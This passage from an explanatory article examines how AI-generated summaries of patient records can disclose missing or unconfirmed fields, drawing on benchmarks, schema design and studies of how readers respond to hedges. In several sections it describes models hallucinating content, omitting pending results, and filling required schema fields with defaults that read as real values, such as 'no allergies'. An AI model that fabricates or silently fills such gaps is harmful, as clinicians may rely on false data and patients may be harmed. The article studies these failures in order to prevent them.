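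According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, the February 2025 version of the spec gave the rule against lying more authority than "Express uncertainty" and "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", which were only guidelines. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, observe that the company specifies only a vague ranking, in which a correct answer is better than no answer and no answer is better than a wrong one. For a summary, "no answer" could mean either saying that data is missing or not mentioning it, and the ranking doesn't distinguish between them.

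Anthropic has published a test that is closer to the case of a blank field. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes 500 prompts with missing attachments or unfilled placeholders, used to test whether the model invents the content. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests.) A missing attachment is easier to notice than one blank among dozens of filled fields, though, so a model could do well on this test and still leave a pending result out of a summary.

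Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. But the same model seldom gave a valid refusal on Shi and colleagues' altered data files. A hospital choosing a model would therefore need to ask how often it discloses that a record is incomplete, as well as how often it hallucinates.

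## Formats and displays that keep gaps visible

Even a model that reliably reports gaps has to select which ones to report, because listing every blank would make the few that matter hard to find. Developers can make some of these choices in advance when they design the format the model fills in and the screen that displays the result.

### Which gaps deserve a mention

A summary should mention a missing value if knowing it could change the reader's decision and the reader would expect it to be on file or might assume a value, even unconsciously. This rule is based on the experiments on omission neglect and is not a published standard.

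The answer depends on the reader. Suppose the invented heart patient's record also has blank fields for a telephone number and for whether the patient needs an interpreter. A doctor is considering amoxicillin for a chest infection, and a clerk is booking a follow-up visit.

| Gap | Doctor prescribing amoxicillin | Clerk booking a visit |
|---|---|---|
| Allergies (blank) | Mention: the doctor might assume there are none, and a penicillin allergy would rule out the drug | Leave out |
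| Kidney function test (pending) | Mention: poor kidney function can change the dose | Mention: the visit may need to wait for the result |
| Smoking (not asked) | Leave out: the answer wouldn't change the prescription | Leave out |
| Telephone number (blank) | Leave out | Mention: the clerk can't call to confirm |
| Interpreter (blank) | Leave out: the doctor is already talking to the patient | Mention: the clerk might assume that the patient doesn't need one |

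The doctor's list would depend on the task. Someone investigating the breathlessness would want to know that nobody has asked about smoking. A general summary for whoever opens the chart next has to serve several tasks, so it needs a longer list.

If the summary mentions heart failure, it should also include the word "provisional", whatever the task.

Decision theory has an exact version of the test of whether a value could change a decision. Let U(a, x) be how good the result of action a is when the missing value is x, and let E be the average over the possible values of x. The value of finding out x before acting is

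E[max_a U(a, x)] − max_a E[U(a, x)].

The first term is the average result if the reader can choose the best action for each value. The second is the best average result from a single action chosen without knowing the value. If the same action is best for every value, as in the clerk's case with allergy information, the two terms are equal and the information is worth nothing.

For the doctor, suppose that 10% of such patients are allergic to penicillin. Amoxicillin is 5 points better than another antibiotic for a patient without the allergy and 100 points worse for a patient with it. These numbers are invented.

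| What the doctor does | Average result compared with the other antibiotic |
|---|---|
| Assumes there is no allergy and prescribes amoxicillin | 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5 |
| Sees that the field is blank and prescribes the other antibiotic | 0 |
| Sees that the field is blank, asks, and prescribes accordingly | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |

Under the formula, the patient's answer is worth 4.5 points if the doctor knows it is missing. A doctor who takes silence to mean "no allergies" starts from −5.5, so a sentence that prompts the question is worth 10 points to that doctor. This is why the rule also covers what the reader might assume.

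### Two conventions from medicine

Doctors already choose which absences to record in a similar way. A *pertinent negative* is a symptom or finding whose absence helps narrow the diagnosis. A note about the invented patient might include "no chest pain" and "no leg swelling", because both bear on the cause of breathlessness, but not "no toothache".

A pertinent negative records that someone checked for a relevant finding and it was absent. Relevance could also be used to choose which gaps to mention. If the absence of chest pain would be worth mentioning, so is the fact that nobody asked about it. The wording has to distinguish "no chest pain" from "not asked about chest pain."

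The International Patient Summary, a standard for short records that can follow a patient to another hospital or country, requires every summary to have sections for allergies, medicines and problems. If a section has nothing to list, the summary must record whether the patient is known to have none or the information is missing.

For the invented patient, the medicines section would list bisoprolol, the problems section would list heart failure with its status, and the allergies section would show that no information is available. The rule therefore makes only one of the three gaps visible, because it doesn't require a line about smoking or the kidney test.

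With a fixed rule, nobody has to guess what the reader is about to do, though the clerk has to read one irrelevant line about allergies. A hospital could use the three sections as a minimum and list other gaps depending on the task.

### Formats that make a model fill the blank

Many programs ask a model for structured output instead of prose, usually in JSON, a text format that pairs each field name with a value. A schema specifies which fields are required and what type of value each can hold. If a required field can't be null, the model has to put a value there even when the source doesn't give one.

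Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SO-Bench*, provide a clear example. Their benchmark, from Apple, has about 1,800 images, such as menus, forms and charts, each paired with a schema for the model to fill in. The prompt includes rules for required fields that the model can't extract from the image. It should use the schema's own default if there is one, and otherwise a default for the type of field. This is what those rules would produce for the invented patient, if a developer made every field required and allowed no nulls:

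| Required field | Rule | Output | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has allergies (true or false) | Use false | false | No allergies |
| Cigarettes per day (a number) | Use 0 | 0 | Doesn't smoke |
| Smoking status (current, former or never) | Use the first permitted value | current | Smokes |
| Kidney function (a number, minimum 1) | Use the lowest valid number | 1 | Kidney failure |
| Date of kidney test | Use 1 January 1970 | 1970-01-01 | An old test or an error |
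| Name of allergy (text) | Use "#" | # | Not a real value |

The output contradicts itself on smoking, and only the last two rows look odd enough to make a reader suspicious. Even a program that knows the rules can't tell a default "false" from a real one. If another model then summarized this output, "no allergies" would be faithful to its input.

The same prompt forbids hallucinated values, so Feng and colleagues evidently intend the defaults as placeholders. They applied the same rules when they created the correct answers, which makes outputs easy to compare, but they didn't test what happens when a person or another model reads the defaults. The rules also permit null wherever the schema does, so a developer can avoid most of the problem by allowing null in every field and adding a second field to record why a value is missing.

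Output can fit a schema and still contain wrong values. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the benchmark, produced output that fitted the schema 97.7% of the time, but it got every field right in only 18.9% of cases, even with lenient matching. Feng and colleagues also tested six models in their developers' structured-output modes, which are meant to enforce the schema. All six matched fewer fields than they did with ordinary prompts, by 1.7 to 5.1 percentage points. The benchmark doesn't show how many of these errors involved missing values.

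### Offering "not documented" as an answer

A schema can include an answer for missing information. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) used such a schema for hospital discharge summaries. It has 17 questions, such as whether the patient had an acute kidney injury or a referral for cardiac rehabilitation. The answer is "yes" if the note affirms the item, "no" if the note explicitly denies it, and "not documented" if the note doesn't mention it.

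Murin tested whether the answers depend on the prompt's wording. One prompt described the task in prose, a second told the model to quote evidence before answering, and a third was a questionnaire. Two sizes of GPT-5.4 answered all three for the same 1,500 notes.

The measure was again Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. The correction for chance matters when one answer dominates. If two prompts each gave "not documented" for 90% of notes and "no" for the rest, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% by chance. An observed agreement of 94% would then be a kappa of only 0.67.

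| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Three answers | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| "No" and "not documented" merged | 0.81 | 0.91 |

In a larger pool of 6,500 notes, 68.6% of the disagreements between prompts were between "no" and "not documented", 29.4% were between "yes" and "not documented", and only 1.9% were between "yes" and "no". The prompts mostly differed on whether a note recorded a negative or left a gap.

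Changing the model had a larger effect than changing the prompt. When both model sizes answered the same prompt, the median kappa was between 0.32 and 0.43, and merging the two answers raised it to about 0.7. The questionnaire also seemed more likely to turn a missing assessment of mental state into "intact", which would fill a gap.

These figures measure consistency, not accuracy. Nobody checked the answers against the notes, so two prompts could produce the same wrong answer. The results also come from one family of models, with reasoning turned off, and from one US hospital's notes.

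Murin suggests merging the two answers for users who only need to know whether something is present. In a summary, that would remove the distinction between "no known allergies" and a blank. His other suggestion, a separate field for whether the note covers the subject, suits summaries better. The model would record whether the note mentions allergies before recording whether the patient has any.

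### Status labels, fixed lines and linked tables

Before the model writes anything, software can also record why a whole category of data is missing. *EHRSummarizer* proposes attaching one of five labels to each clinical domain, such as allergies or procedures. For each label, the table adds an example sentence about allergies and what a doctor might do next.

| Label | Meaning | Sentence in the summary | Next step |
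|---|---|---|---|
| Present | The software retrieved and summarized data | "The patient is allergic to penicillin." | Use the entry |
| Queried-empty | The software looked and found no entries | "The allergy list has no entries." | Ask the patient |
| Unavailable | The hospital's interface doesn't offer this data | "This tool has no access to allergy data." | Open the chart |
| Error | Retrieval failed or timed out | "The allergy list didn't load." | Try again |
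| Not queried | The software wasn't set up to look | "This summary doesn't cover allergies." | Open the chart |

Without the labels, the last four cases could all go unmentioned, and readers could not tell them apart. The paper proposes the labels but reports no results for them.

They are also too coarse to show some gaps. The invented record includes a blood pressure reading, so a domain that combined measurements with laboratory results would count as present even though the kidney result is missing. Each important field within a domain would need its own label.

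A simpler option is a fixed line that ordinary code writes from the nulls and status codes and adds to the model's text:

> Missing: allergies (no reason on file). Not asked: smoking. Pending: kidney function test. Unconfirmed: heart failure.

The model can't omit this line, even when the paragraph has a word limit. The line should also appear when there are no gaps, with wording such as "Missing: none of the nine fields checked". Otherwise a reader couldn't tell a complete record from a fault in the code. The paragraph can still contradict the line, for example by saying "no known allergies" when the line lists allergies as missing, so the software would have to check the paragraph against the nulls and block or correct it.

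The fullest display puts the summary beside the table and links them in both directions. Linking each sentence to its field helps readers catch claims the summary added, and linking each field to its sentence helps them find what it left out. With the four-claim summary of the invented record, readers could see that five of the nine rows have no linked sentence: three gaps, one recorded negative and one provisional diagnosis.

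For a full hospital record, the table would have to be limited to fields that matter for the task.

### How readers respond to stated uncertainty

None of these displays helps unless readers act on what they see. The closest experiments tested statements that an answer might be wrong.

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the eight. For two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but…"). The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

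| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct overall | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had effects in the same direction, but they weren't significant. On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw first-person hedges still did much worse than people who never saw the AI's answers.

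Hedging a correct answer can also make people less accurate. In the group with impersonal hedges, people were right 94.8% of the time when the AI gave a correct answer without a hedge, and 83.1% when it hedged. People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again.

About 21% of people who saw first-person hedges blamed the system's limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw impersonal ones. People who saw impersonal hedges more often thought that the sources conflicted or that the question was hard. This suggests using impersonal wording for a blank field, because the gap is in the record. A doctor who reads "I'm not sure about allergies" might expect to find the answer in the chart, whereas "the record has no entry for allergies" makes it clear that someone has to ask.

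Small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% with "I am sure it's". The percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

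### Vague caveats cost more trust than exact ones

A developer might worry that admitting gaps will make people distrust the whole summary. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this concern, with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the United Kingdom, tigers in India or global warming. One version of the unemployment text gave only the estimate, 1,484,000. Another added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and the third added that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

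| Average rating, all three topics | Estimate only | With a range | With a verbal caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The range made the number seem less certain without significantly reducing trust in it or in the writers. The verbal caveat reduced trust in both. In a second experiment, the caveat again reduced trust in the number, but not in the source. The researchers describe the overall loss of trust across all five experiments as small.

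The range and the caveat differ in precision as well as form, since "somewhat higher or lower" could cover almost any error. The result applies most directly to calculations with missing data. For the clinic with two missing satisfaction scores, "between 40 and 60" probably conveys the uncertainty better than "this average may be affected by missing data". A blank allergies field has no range, but a summary can still state exactly which field is blank and why.

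### Long explanations and confidence scores

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with that of 301 readers. A model's confidence was the probability it assigned to its answer. Readers saw the answer and an explanation, but not that probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

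The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the models' internal probabilities and readers' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The three models, all from 2024 or earlier, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Readers scored about 0.59 to 0.60, not far above guessing. The models' ordinary explanations left out most of the information in their internal probabilities about whether an answer was right.

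In a second experiment, the explanations varied in length and began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers were more confident when the opening was surer. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, although long explanations didn't help them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of confidence and the answer. A long, fluent summary might also make readers too confident, though the experiment used answers to quiz questions.

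When the researchers kept only responses whose wording matched the model's confidence, readers' judgments improved. Readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not, probably because few knew enough to find a better answer. By contrast, a doctor who learns that the allergies field is blank can ask the patient.

A numerical score is shorter than a sentence, but people interpret such scores differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about labels such as "85%". Some took the number as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer. A "record 90% complete" badge could be just as ambiguous, and a doctor couldn't tell from it whether the missing 10% included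 allergies.

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 people, using example answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. Confidence labels and source icons had small effects on people's first impressions, but these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw.

### How far these results apply to missing fields

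The experiments apply best to unverified entries. "Heart failure is a provisional diagnosis" is much like a hedged answer, because the reader gets a claim and a reason to doubt it. In both cases, the reader may remember the claim and forget the doubt.

Disclosing a blank field differs from hedging because it gives the reader no answer to rely on. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people could read "I'm not sure, but it seems like yes" and still answer "yes". A doctor who reads "the record has no entry for allergies" can only ignore the sentence, assume something or find out. Disclosure could change behaviour more than a hedge does, but these experiments didn't test that.

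A statement that a field is empty can also be far more reliable than a hedge, because software can check for an empty field, while a model has to estimate whether its answer is wrong. The hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment gave no information about which answers to doubt, so the experiment may understate the benefit of accurate warnings.

The participants were mostly members of the public answering questions that didn't affect them. Doctors know more, but they are busier and have to take in many facts at once. It is unclear which of these differences matters most.

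### If nobody reads the caveats

The most practical objection is that busy people skip warnings, and there is some evidence for this. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people clicked a source link for only about a third of the AI's answers, although they reported using the links for about two thirds. One participant said it was enough for a link's title to match the answer. An interviewee in Warren and colleagues' study said they probably skip the sources when in a rush. In their survey of 1,000 AI users, only 14 reported always verifying what a chatbot told them.

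This evidence counts most heavily against displays that show the gap only after a click. A link to the allergies field doesn't help a doctor who never opens it. Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred short source excerpts and menus that opened within the answer over pop-up windows, because these took less effort to check. A display can show a blank field without requiring a click.

People do respond to some warnings. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, when an answer opened with a first-person hedge, the share of people who reported basing their final answer on it fell from 73% to 57%, and the share who searched the internet themselves rose from 23% to 34%. However, the participants had time to read, and each answer had at most one hedge.

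Readers have more reason to look at a line that changes with the record and names two or three missing fields than at a routine caveat. Each unimportant gap added to the line makes it easier to skip, which is another reason to be strict about which gaps it lists.

For the most dangerous gaps, a hospital can add safeguards outside the summary. The prescribing screen could show "allergies: no entry" beside the drug's name, or require the doctor to record an answer before prescribing penicillin. But a required answer, like a schema that doesn't allow null, can lead to false entries. A doctor in a hurry may enter "no known allergies" just to get past the screen, so the form should also accept "unable to ask".
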